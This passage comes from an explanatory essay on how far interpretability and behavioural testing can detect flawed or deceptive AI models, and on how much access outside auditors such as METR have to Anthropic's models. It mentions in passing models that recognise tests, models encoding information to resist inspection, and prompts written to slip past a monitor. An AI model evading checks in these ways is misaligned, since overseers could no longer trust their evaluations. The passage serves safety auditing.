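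Amodei is the most optimistic of those who have set out a position. In 2025 he said Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he expected scans of a model's internals to become central to testing the most capable models. He wanted governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability before release. "Most" could mean 51 per cent or 95 per cent, and by the table above, a clean result would be worth about nine times as much at the higher figure.

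Orgad and colleagues argue that internal evidence is necessary because alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve, and tests of its behaviour can't fully establish that. The Sonnet 4.5 audit partly supports this, since the honeypot results alone looked perfect. But their argument doesn't show that current methods for examining a model's internals are good enough.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a more cautious position in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to be a highly reliable safeguard alone, but considers interpretability worth having as one of several layers of protection. Barez and colleagues take much the same view in their November 2026 survey, calling interpretability one part of "defence-in-depth". They accept that partial understanding combined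 with strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for ordinary AI services.

Another layer helps more if it catches flaws that the other layers miss. If two methods each catch half of the flaws, raise 1 per cent false alarms and fail independently, the chance of a flaw after two clean results is about 2.8 per cent. If they always miss the same flaws, the chance stays at about 5.3 per cent, the same as after one clean result. A model that recognises tests could defeat any number of behavioural tests at once, so a method that reads activations may be a better addition than another honeypot. Such a method isn't completely independent of behavioural tests, though. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models might learn to encode information in ways that resist inspection.

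Research from late 2026 may remove one source of doubt about looking inside models, which is whether individual neurons can be understood. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they mostly can. He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if researchers treat positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic's researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

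If this holds for other models, researchers could study a model's neurons directly. Neurons don't depend on how someone trained an autoencoder, so two auditors would at least be looking at the same things. Coverage would remain a problem, because researchers could know what each neuron does without knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer. A model could also carry out a harmful plan using neurons whose individual functions are harmless.

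### Access for outside auditors

The company that built the triage assistant rents its language model, so neither the company nor the hospital can examine the model's activations. Orgad and colleagues point out that the most powerful models, which raise the greatest safety concerns, are often closed in this way. The hospital has to rely on the provider's own audit or on someone the provider lets in. Simula, a Norwegian research centre, notes in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that some results depend on internal methods that the public can't use.

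Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains why the company withholds information. Some of it could help malicious users, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the information to outside evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish.

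These terms are better than the earlier ones. Anthropic could veto METR's October review, although it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much deeper access. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Deeper access also means that readers have to take more on trust. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying of a companion report that some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk "were redacted".

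Even METR can't see the models' architecture. Without it, an auditor could hardly trace a circuit independently, though it could ask Anthropic's staff to run an analysis and then check the results. Such limits address a real security concern, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. But auditors don't need a copy of the weights to use a probe. They could send the probe to the provider, run it on the provider's computers and receive only the scores.

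Publishing audit results carries a different risk. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which features a monitor watches could write prompts that don't activate those features. They recommend that researchers work with the developer to fix a serious weakness before describing it in detail. They also defend open research, because outsiders can find failures that a company's staff miss.

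Critics also doubt that the auditors are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is understaffed, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and holds only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The objection is strongest when a review concludes that a company should stop, because METR can't enforce that conclusion. It matters less when a review exposes a gap in the company's argument, because readers can judge the gap for themselves unless a redaction hides it.

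An auditor with limited access could still measure the sensitivity of a company's methods. It could have a separate team at the company plant flaws in some copies of a model and leave other copies alone. The interpretability team would then try to identify the flawed copies. The auditor would need to choose the flaws and keep the answers secret, but it wouldn't need to see the architecture or publish anything about how the model works. A hospital could then use the numbers of flaws found, flaws missed and false alarms to judge how much to trust a clean result.
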